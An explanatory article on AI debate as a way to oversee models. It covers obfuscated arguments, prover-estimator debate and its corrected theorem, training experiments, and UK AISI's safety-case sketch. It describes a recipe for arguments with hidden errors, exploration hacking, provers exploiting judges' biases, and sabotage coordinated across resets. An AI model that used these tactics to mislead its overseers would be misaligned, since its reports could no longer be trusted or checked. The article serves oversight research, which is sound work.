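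A quick calculation can often show that a number is composite (a whole number above 1 that isn't prime) without finding its factors. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that are extremely hard to find. The honest debater runs a test that shows the number is composite, then defends the test by claiming that a lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test always identifies composite numbers correctly.

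The dishonest debater chooses a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. It has no prime factor greater than X.

At least one of these two claims is false. The dishonest debater chooses X so that they seem equally likely to be true. An opponent who could reliably tell which one to attack could repeat this with narrower and narrower ranges and eventually factor the number.

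*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version with many intervals. For example, the decomposer could split the range of possible factors into a million equal intervals and claim, for each one, that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, so a random claim has at least a 99.9998% chance of being true. Each interval contains more than 10^610 numbers, far too many to search.

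The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint by saying that the proof of the primality test contains a mistake it can't locate. Whichever argument the debaters pursue, they reach a step that one side calls correct and the other calls probably correct. Such a step is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so if nobody finds a mistake, the judge has good reason to think there isn't one. The judge could also refuse to accept arguments that depend on searching for factors. They are more worried about cases where the two arguments look alike, and note that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

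### Exactly one false leaf

Their other example works for any false claim, F. The decomposer picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and whose truth neither side knows. It then claims:

1. A
2. A implies F

Claim 1 is A and claim 2 is "A implies F", so together they imply F. Claim 2 is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false. It is claim 1 if A is false and claim 2 if A is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can only guess which claim is false.

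The decomposer then splits both claims again, using two new statements, B and C. It supports A with "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". It supports "A implies F" in the same way, with C in place of B. This gives four leaves, of which exactly one is false:

| What is true | The false leaf |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B implies A |
| A is false and B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
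| A is true and C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

The strange wording in the table ensures that a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim into one true and one false. A false claim's tree therefore has exactly one false leaf, however often the decomposer splits it. That is one leaf in 1,024 after ten rounds, and one in about a million after 20. If the decomposer had instead supported A with "B" and "B implies A", "B" could be false even when A was true, and the tree could have two false leaves.

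If the new statements are all independent coin tosses, every leaf is equally likely to be the false one, so an opponent can only guess which branch leads to it. The judge examines a true leaf in almost every debate, and the dishonest side wins.

Li and colleagues proved that no way of choosing leaves avoids this. If every claim splits into two that must both be true, over ten levels, a checker that reaches the right verdict 95% of the time must be able to look up at least 0.9 × 2^10, or about 922, of the 1,024 leaves. That count includes any leaves that an honest opponent looks up on the judge's behalf. The proof assumes that a checker can only consult human judgement, one question at a time. Stronger methods exist for computations whose inner workings can be inspected, but using them here would require something like reading the code of human judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

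### A recipe for ordinary arguments

Few real arguments consist of nested implications, so Barnes and Christiano also give a rough recipe for writing obfuscated arguments in ordinary language:

1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim is substantial enough to support the answer, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
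4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Defend both of these statements in the same way.

For instance, the model might defend the new drug's safety by claiming that the drug doesn't slow the liver enzyme that breaks down the blood thinner. This is probably true if the combination is safe, but it may also be true if the combination is dangerous, because the drug could cause bleeding in some other way. After many rounds, the model is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to easily support a false conclusion.

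A decomposer trained for approval could learn to write arguments with errors that neither side can locate, because people accept those arguments. This doesn't require a plan to deceive, because the decomposer doesn't need to know whether its answer is right.

### Knowing that a total is wrong

The problem had already come up in OpenAI's 2019 tests of debate, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side argued that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued that one pipe squirts farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes and colleagues report that the honest side was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

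A judge might well find the point about perpetual motion more convincing, but would then be weighing two whole arguments against each other. The researchers wanted verdicts to rest on one very small claim because they thought this was more likely to work in subjects that the judge doesn't understand. The hospital's critic is in the same position. The committee could believe the foreign records over the 200 claims, but it would then have to give up on settling the matter by checking one small claim.

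Barnes and colleagues also describe a counting problem in which the argument contains several errors. Suppose a group of hospitals knows that exactly 10,000 patients recovered, but has only rough estimates for its departments. A dishonest model gives the total as 10,008 and repeatedly splits it in half, adjusting the estimates so that they add up to its figure. After ten rounds there are 1,024 sets of patients, each small enough to count exactly. In the simplest case, the model's figures for eight of the sets are one patient too high and the rest are correct.

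The honest side knows the total is eight too high but not which groups are wrong. Each time it has to choose a half at random, it loses about half of the remaining errors, so after three rounds it expects to have only one left to find. After ten rounds, it reaches a wrong group less than 1% of the time. A few extra errors therefore help very little if the tree is deep.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano's main evidence comes from physics problems of the kind used in the 2019 tests. The debaters included researchers on the project and paid contractors. The judges were online workers whose verdicts were at first poor, partly because they didn't pay attention. The researchers then gave candidates a short test and accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement ensured that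 the debate problems were still hard for the judges.

The researchers published obfuscated arguments for three problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree of subquestions, and each subquestion has an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers below a question are supposed to imply the dishonest answer to that question. In one tree, for example, two "yes" answers are supposed to show that something speeds up. The argument fails if an answer doesn't follow from those below it, or if a dishonest answer is clearly worse than the honest one. At the early branches, nobody could tell which half contained the mistake, and the researchers saw no easy way to find it short of examining every node.

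They also wrote out parts of honest arguments for comparison, and these were large too. Each tree in one set had around 30 nodes when less than half of it had been written out. Another tree had more than 20 nodes, but only one of its branches had reached a leaf. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular node, and would have had to reorganise that part of the argument. An error in any one of many nodes could undermine an honest conclusion, just as it could a dishonest one.

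The two sides also disagreed very little at the leaves. In one honest argument, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

The rules of debate already dealt with part of this difficulty. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The rules therefore used a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The honest debater's average penalty is then 0.098 and the dishonest one's is 0.184. But this scoring works only if the judge can reliably determine whether the statement is true, and a judge who misjudges one leaf in 20 can't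 reliably separate 98% from 99.99%.

These cases don't show how often obfuscated arguments succeed. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, such arguments are possible for every physics question they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them". Barnes was pessimistic about the problem but didn't think the team had established it in a way that should convince other people.

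Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscation arose naturally in this work, and suggest that debates in some settings are likely to drift towards it. The pipe debate supports the first point, since the bad argument seems to have come up during ordinary debate. The second is harder to infer from a few problems debated by people who were looking for weaknesses, and nobody in these tests trained a model to see whether it would learn to obfuscate.

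### The same problem in amplification

Amplification has no opponent, but a decomposition can still contain questions that the model can't answer. Barnes and Christiano describe this as the equivalent of an obfuscated argument. They add that without unpacking the whole tree, people can't always tell whether it reached a wrong answer in this way or is a good tree with a right answer.

The million intervals show how this could happen. Suppose that the model being trained is asked whether a composite number is prime, and the question is split into a million questions about whether each interval contains a factor. The model can't search the intervals, but it has learned that "no" is almost always correct, so it answers "no" every time. At least 99.9998% of its answers are right. The joining step is also right, because a number with no factors in any interval would be prime, but the conclusion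 that this number is prime is wrong.

Amplification then trains the next model on that conclusion. A developer who tests the model on a sample of subquestions would see nearly perfect accuracy. The model could have run a primality test, which would have been a better decomposition, but the finished tree doesn't show that the model chose questions nobody could answer.

In the hospital, the equivalent leaf might be "Does the drug affect any other enzyme that matters here?" A model may say "no" because most drugs don't, or because it has read the relevant studies, and the two answers look identical. Letting the model reply "I don't know" helps only if it uses that reply honestly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a new way to lie that comes with harder questions, which is to claim an answer when the truth is "I don't know".

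### What debate can verify

Early optimism about debate came partly from complexity theory, which groups problems by the time, memory or proof they require. In the table, a proof is "short" if its length grows at a manageable rate with the problem's size, n, roughly like n² rather than 2^n.

| Procedure | Class | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| A judge reads one proof | NP | Those where a "yes" has a short proof |
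| Debate between unlimited debaters | PSPACE | Those that a computer with limited memory could answer, however long it took |
| The same, with cross-examination | NEXP | Those where a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long |
| Debate between debaters with limited computing power | MA | Those where a "yes" has a short proof that a judge can check with the help of random choices |

Irving and colleagues proved the PSPACE result, and cross-examination later extended it to NEXP. In both cases the judge's work stays manageable, so the benefit seemed very large. For example, a machine running a trillion steps a second would need about 40 billion years to carry out a computation of 2^100 steps. But if a debater misreports the result, an opponent with unlimited computing power can find the wrong step and lead the judge to it by halving the disputed part of the computation 100 times.

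An opponent with ordinary computing power can't locate some errors in a decomposition. Li and colleagues point out that, in the original debate result, the opponent has to work out which part is flawed, which may be far harder than writing the parts. Barnes and Christiano never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power. They hoped that models could represent huge problems in clever ways and unpack a small part of them for the judge.

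They came to think that this was too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. Their formal version limits the debaters to P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a manageable time. What the judge can verify then falls to MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, after a powerful wizard who supplies a proof and a king who checks it. The proof can still be too long for an unaided person, but somebody has to be able to write it out in full.

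*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing models that solve PSPACE problems should centre on learning, which the PSPACE result leaves out. The result is about perfect debaters and doesn't show that training will produce them. The paper notes that the result still makes it tempting to conclude that a person could supervise such models.

The limit matters in practice because experts know many things that they can't prove to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can justify that confidence with an argument whose every step is clear to a non-expert. A physicist may prefer to analyse a problem through energy rather than forces because this has worked on hundreds of earlier problems. To defend this preference in a debate, a model would have to say how well the approach worked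 on each half of its training examples, then on each quarter, and so on. Barnes told Filan that no efficient model would remember these results, and that debate would need to be combined with some other method for checking such knowledge.

### Objections and replies

Some readers thought that an expert would recognise an obfuscated argument even without finding the flaw. The honest debater could then shift the debate to the argument's suspicious structure. Barnes and Christiano agree that this is the obvious next step, but an obfuscated argument only has to look normal to the judge. An expert's suspicion may rest on a feeling that one approach usually makes problems messier, a kind of knowledge that debate handles badly. Barnes told Filan that some arguments in mechanics looked "a bit fishy", but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. Judges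 with no training in a subject would be in that position most of the time.

Judges could also require simpler arguments, or arguments that follow the debater's own reasoning. This would exclude many honest arguments, because an honest debater often has to replace its intuitions and shortcuts with long explanations for the judge. One reader proposed that both debaters write out their complete arguments at the start, so that each can quote any unsupported statement in the other's. The researchers replied that this works and is close to how they expected to run debate in practice. But it applies only to arguments short enough to write out, which is the limit MA describes.

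Another reader wondered whether physics is unusual. The researchers said they would welcome systematic tests. They added that people may not be naturally good at writing such arguments, while models might be. If so, tests with human debaters would understate the problem.

Obfuscated arguments may also be hard to construct in most subjects. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argued that the decomposer has to spread a small chance of error over many leaves without contradicting itself, which is easy with prime factors but may be much harder elsewhere. The reply was that weak versions are probably common, for example when a model is asked for the best of something and offers the best it has found so far. An opponent can often expose these by searching for longer. Factoring is a harder case because a long search can produce nothing until it finds a factor.

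The same post suggests a test for a decomposer that only pretends to know its answers. The opponent picks two large primes, multiplies them and gives the product to a fresh copy of the decomposer. If the copy answers that the intervals contain no factors, the opponent reveals the primes and wins. To use this test in the hospital, a critic would need to know of an interaction between two drugs that the model didn't know about.

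The test works only if the opponent can create questions with known answers and the copy cannot tell them from real ones. Neither condition always holds. Some problems based on cryptographic functions, for instance, are as hard to create with a known answer as they are to solve. A reader also pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know" to the test question and still claim to know the answers in the real debate. According to the reply, this would count against the decomposer only if the two sets of questions were known to be similarly difficult, and nobody knew how to define such similarity usefully.

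## A debate protocol that penalises arguments no one can check

Obfuscated arguments succeed because the usual rules of debate require the opponent to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and the debater who wrote the claims has to show that one of those estimates is wrong. A debater who can't find the false claim in its own argument can't show which estimate is wrong.

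Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026. They call the decomposer the prover and the second model the estimator.

### How a debate proceeds

Suppose the question is whether the hospital's new drug is safe to take with the blood thinner. The prover chooses the subquestions but can't change the rule for joining their answers, which everyone knows before the debate starts. The rule might require every answer to be yes, or most of them.

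1. The prover answers yes or no. The estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes. A program draws a yes or a no with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and writes the subquestions.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subquestions. The program draws one combination, and the joining rule turns it into a yes (1) or a no (0).
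4. If the prover said "too low", its reward is this result minus the estimator's probability. If it said "too high", the reward has the opposite sign, and if it said "about right", the reward is zero. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
5. The prover picks one subquestion, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with the estimator's probability for that subquestion.
6. At a leaf, a person's judgement replaces the result of the joining rule and settles the last reward.

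For example, the estimator might give a 30% chance that the combination is safe, and the prover might mark this as too low. The prover gains 0.7 if the drawn answers lead to yes and loses 0.3 if they lead to no. It gains on average only if the estimator's answers to the subquestions imply a probability above 30%. Until the last round, the protocol therefore tests only whether the estimator's answers are consistent with each other.

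The prover can earn more in later rounds. With three levels of splitting and a maximum that quadruples each round, it can earn 1/256 for its first answer, up to 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 in the next three rounds, and up to 1 at the leaf.

At the leaf, the protocol asks the prover for its evidence without showing it the rest of the debate. Like the saved copies in cross-examination, this keeps the prover from adjusting its evidence to suit the path the debate took.

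### One false claim among 200

Suppose the prover defends the combination with 200 claims that must all be true, but exactly one is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the conclusion no chance of being true. It treats exactly one claim as false, with each equally likely to be the one, so each has a 1/200 chance of being false, or 1/q with q claims.

The prover now has to pick a claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. If it says that 99.5% is too low, it gains 0.005 when the claim is true and loses 0.995 when the claim is false. Across the 200 claims, it gains 0.005 199 times and loses 0.995 once, which cancels exactly. Saying "too high" does no better. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, a typical estimate is off by only about 1/q².

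The estimator has to describe how the claims are related as well as how likely each one is. If it gave each of the 200 claims an independent 0.5% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true would be about 37%. That would contradict its estimate that the conclusion is false, and the prover could exploit the inconsistency.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer often can't find a bug but can tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. The estimator quantifies the same kind of doubt.

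But a prover that could identify the false claim could pick it, answer "too high" and gain 0.995. A reader raised this case in reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language summary of the protocol. Geoffrey Irving answered that the estimator needs the same knowledge as the prover. Developers could use two similar models and give the estimator the prover's reasoning or context. Irving accepted that the protocol would not work against a stronger or very different prover. A hospital therefore couldn't use a small trusted model as the estimator for a much more capable decomposer.

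### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

The estimator can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose all 200 claims are true and the drugs are safe together. A dishonest estimator can still say that exactly one claim is false, but that it could be any of them. The honest prover can pick any claim and say "too low", but it gains only 0.005. If the estimator had admitted that the conclusion was true, the prover would have earned 1/16, over 12 times as much, with one level of splitting and the same factor of four.

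An honest prover therefore needs an argument in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability and measure it with a constant, ρ, which is lower for more stable arguments. If the estimator's probability for each answer is off by at most ε, its probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε.

Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that needs support from most published papers and has it from two thirds. The constant for this claim is 4. To see why, suppose the claim is that a drug works, and eight of 12 studies support it. Two of the eight would have to be wrong for the claim to lose its majority. The estimator can sort the eight into four pairs and assign each pair a 1% chance of being wrong together, with never more than one pair wrong at a time. Each study then has only a 1% chance of being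 wrong, but the conclusion has a 4% chance of being wrong.

If all 12 studies favoured the drug, six would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, and the constant would be 2. If the rule requires every part to be true, the constant equals the number of parts, so the argument with 200 claims has a constant of 200. Li and colleagues use this constant to decide when a critic can reject an argument as too sensitive.

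An honest prover can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. For each judgement the argument depends on, the prover supplies several independent pieces of evidence, and the joining rule takes the majority result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that enough independent evidence always produces a stable decomposition. But the protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. If the evidence comes from ten trials that all relied on the same flawed blood test, the vote looks stable but the conclusion can still be wrong.

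This affects safety as well as usefulness. An unstable argument only makes an honest prover lose its reward, but wrongly treating evidence as independent can reward a wrong conclusion, because the vote is no longer an answer to the question people asked.

### The corrected theorem

The theorem has two halves. The first is about an honest prover that has a decomposition with d levels and a stability constant of ρ, and that can answer every subquestion in it. Whatever the estimator does, this prover's average payoff is at least

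1 / ρ^(d+1).

With a constant of 4 and three levels, that is 1/4^4, or 1/256.

The proof works because the rewards grow as fast as the estimator's errors can shrink. Suppose the right answer is yes and the estimator dishonestly gives yes a probability of 60%, an error of 40 percentage points. To stay consistent, it must make an error of at least 10 points on one of the subquestions, and the honest prover picks that subquestion. The error can shrink to 2.5 points at the next level and to 0.625 points at the leaf. A human judge then exposes the error, and the prover gains 0.00625.

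If the estimator had reported truthfully in the first round of subquestions instead, the prover would have gained 0.4 × 1/64, also 0.00625. The estimator's initial report of 60% had reduced the prover's first reward by 0.4 × 1/256, or about 0.0016. Misreporting therefore loses the estimator about four times as much as it saves.

The second half is about provers that give wrong answers. For any strategy that a prover adopts, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to at most

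(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can reduce by doing more work. With the same constant and depth, a prover that answers 80% of questions correctly gets at most 0.8/256 plus the margin. This half holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable and nobody can answer the subquestions. If honest arguments with a low enough constant exist for nearly all the questions, the prover does best by answering nearly all of them correctly.

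The error in the 2025 version concerned this theorem, and correcting it changed both the theorem's requirement and its guarantee. The earlier version required the conclusion's probability to change by at most half as much as the probabilities of the parts, and it guaranteed an honest prover a payoff of roughly 1/n, where n is the length of the question. That requirement is reasonable when errors occur separately, but when they occur together, as in the four pairs of studies, the conclusion can be more doubtful than any of its parts. The corrected version allows for this, so the constant is at least 1 for any rule whose result depends on the answers, and the guaranteed payoff falls with every level.

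In both versions, the second half holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. It also assumes that the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then adapts to it. Game theorists call the outcome of this kind of game a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover during training.

### The estimator's work

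The estimator has to assign a probability to every combination of answers, and q yes-or-no subquestions have 2^q combinations. The proof limits its work to a constant times

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η².

Each extra subquestion multiplies this by a little more than eight. The factor 2^(3q) is about 262,000 for six subquestions and about 69 billion for the 12 drug studies. The margin also has to be much smaller than the honest payoff. If η is a tenth of 1/256, dividing by η² multiplies the result by about 6.6 million.

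These figures are upper limits, and some cases are much easier. With one false claim among 200, the estimator just divides one by 200. But the general guarantee is practical only if each question splits into few parts. An honest prover that adds evidence to make its argument stable also gives the estimator more work.

The proof also doesn't give developers a way to build the estimator. It only shows that a suitable one of limited size exists. Its procedure starts with some set of probabilities and looks for a test within the prover's abilities that can tell them apart from the true answers. If there is one, the procedure adjusts the probabilities to pass it, then looks for another. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains, so the prover can't exploit the remaining errors. Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. Developers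 have to find the estimator through training instead.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Jonah Brown-Cohen, avoided some of these weaknesses with a protocol in which a critic picks parts at random. It covers the same class of stable problems. Its guarantee holds for each question separately, and each side does best by being honest, whatever the other side does.

Their proof that some trees force a checker to look up most of the leaves also gives a minimum number of human judgements for other constants. With a constant of at least 4 at every step and three levels, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 human judgements.

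### When the joining rule accepts an incomplete list

The theorem assumes that correct answers to the subquestions lead to the correct conclusion. The prover can't change the joining rule, but it can still give the rule an incomplete list of subquestions.

Suppose the hospital's prover leaves out the question about other medicines. The estimator takes the blood thinner into account, so it gives the switch only a 10% chance of being right. The five remaining answers are all true and all favour the new drug, and the estimator would lose at the leaf if it rated them unlikely. The joining rule therefore returns "switch". The estimator loses because of its accurate estimate, and the prover, which had challenged that estimate as too low, collects 0.9 times the reward for that round.

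Training on such debates would teach the estimator to predict the rule's verdict on the list and to ignore what the list leaves out. The protocol gives it no way to object that a question is missing. Li and colleagues let the joining rule reject a decomposition that people can't easily verify, and the prover then loses. That would protect the hospital only if the rule, or the people who apply it, could detect that the list was incomplete.

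### Writing out the whole argument

Another way to prevent obfuscation is to make debaters write out their reasoning in enough detail that a person with enough time could check all of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proposed this in 2023 for two models that compete to convince a judge. An opponent can recheck the steps and point to a wrong one, so a person only has to judge that step.

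In the paper's example, a model drafts a contract in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. It is impractical for people to read every contract the model produces in training. Under this protocol, the number of human judgements per debate stays the same however long the contract is. "Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater have a manageable amount of work. The honest debater also wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power, which prover-estimator debate does not guarantee.

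In return, someone has to be able to write the full argument. If each question splits into 99 parts over three levels, the debaters have to produce nearly a million leaves so that a person can judge one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for a programmer, this would mean writing documentation that explains how and why every piece of the code works and answers every plausible criticism in advance.

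*How to Avoid Debate* does without the second debater, but the whole computation has to be fixed at the start. Li and colleagues explain that, in addition, either the result has to hold even if a small share of the human answers are wrong, or those answers have to follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a strict form of stability.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving that the new work was impressive but should not much change people's views about whether the problem is serious. Barnes thinks the protocol does not solve the original examples.

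The original problem was to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and fragile. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring both. Prover-estimator debate does something similar, protecting the judge from the dishonest argument by giving up on the honest one. For example, every step in the proof that a primality test works has to hold, so an estimator can cast doubt on that proof just as it can on a false claim that a number has no factors.

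Barnes pointed out that the debaters can quickly tell whether a lemma is sound, but can't quickly factor a large number. A better protocol would detect whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. It could then accept some long, unstable arguments.

Irving agreed with Barnes. The summary had already said that the protocol needs stability to be useful, and that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving added that follow-up experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. He hoped to run more debates with people and build question sets designed to provoke obfuscation.

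The 2026 correction makes the loss more gradual but doesn't remove it. A proof of 1,024 steps, split in half ten times, has a constant of 2 at every level because both halves have to be right. An honest prover can therefore count on a reward of only 1/2^11, or 1/2,048, which would matter only if the estimator's margin were extremely small.

How much is lost depends on how often people need such arguments. Barnes thought it plausible that obfuscated arguments are hard to construct in most subjects, and that the honest debaters in the physics experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes also thought it easy to find things a model knows but can't defend with a short, stable argument. One example, from Christiano, is a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translated texts.

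Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving on debate, suggested testing this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for a claim about naturalness would look like.

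### An attempt to train models with the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. In each debate, the prover defended one answer, split its claim into subclaims and chose one to pursue. The estimator, which could read the passage, gave each subclaim a probability. Larger commercial models judged the leaves in place of people.

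Both roles started from Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth round, in line with the advice to let the estimator adapt. They repeated the experiment with models of three and eight billion parameters.

None of the models clearly learned the game. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. With the larger models, the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero.

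A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The first subclaim did not represent the answer under debate, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level. If the subclaims don't bear on the answer, a verdict on a leaf provides no evidence about it, and neither model receives a useful reward. The provers couldn't reliably write a relevant decomposition, which is a much more basic problem than obfuscation.

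Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not merely a result of using small models. They think ordinary training may not lead to honest strategies even when the rewards favour honesty in theory. They may be right, but the experiment can't establish this, because all three models were far weaker than the best models of 2026, the debates were shallow, and the eight-billion-parameter model had only 120 rounds of training, which took four days.

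The training also departed from the theory. Guan and Hou rewarded the estimator for matching the judge's verdicts on subclaims, whereas in the protocol it gains what the prover loses. To approximate stability, they asked the judge about each leaf several times and took the majority verdict. Majority voting reduces random errors in judging a leaf but doesn't make the conclusion less sensitive to the leaves.

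They did not test deliberate obfuscation, and they planted no flaw in any debate where neither side could find it. They propose that later work first make the judge's verdicts reliable, then check that subclaims relate to the claims above them, and train the estimator on its own before the two models compete. It would make sense to test hidden flaws only after that.

### What a safety case would also need

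Even a protocol that models could learn would be only part of an argument that a system is safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set out the rest in 2025 in a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate to train a model that does AI research inside a company. It has to establish four claims:

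- Training has brought the models close to the best strategies in the debate game.
- Models that play those strategies give wrong answers at most a small share of the time.
- That share does not rise once the company puts the model to work.
- Mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The theorem mainly supports the second claim. The first could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. For instance, an estimator might never assign low probabilities to a certain kind of false claim. UK AISI wants evidence that the models aren't passing up such rewards, but says nobody knows how to get it reliably. One idea is to keep the prover fixed and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the prover was probably not holding back.

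The second claim also depends on good human judgement. The sketch compares debate to an imaginary process in which the models write out every argument and counterargument and people judge every branch. Debate is supposed to reach the same result with much less work. If people are consistently biased, the full process gives wrong answers, and debate will reproduce them.

A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary described how a prover could exploit such a bias. If people always rate gloomy claims as improbable, the prover can write gloomy subclaims and steer the debate towards them. If the estimator predicts the biased verdicts, its answers will be inconsistent with each other, and if it gives the true probabilities, it will lose at the leaf, where people judge the claim. Irving replied that some protocols may resist some kinds of bias, but called the problem a big one. UK AISI suggests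 letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be consistently wrong.

Another gap, according to the sketch, is that the prover can define a term such as "patients over 70" differently in different subclaims. Cross-examination is meant to catch this but prover-estimator debate is not, so UK AISI hopes later protocols will combine the two.

To support the third claim, the company would keep training the model on debates about its work after deployment. The model can still make some mistakes before training corrects them, so the fourth claim requires a setting where a few mistakes cannot do serious harm. In the sketch, one copy of the model works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection. It sends back a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. A second version of the model debates the paper repeatedly, and the company uses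 the paper only if it passes every time.

UK AISI's argument requires the company to assume that the model's remaining mistakes are the most harmful ones available and that they serve a single plan. If the model takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are bad, the argument works only if sabotage would take clearly more than about ten bad actions. It fails if the model can coordinate across resets, or if one bad action is enough. One could be enough in the hospital's case, since a single wrong recommendation might harm many patients before anyone retrained the model. UK AISI does not think that anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind, even in the low-stakes setting.
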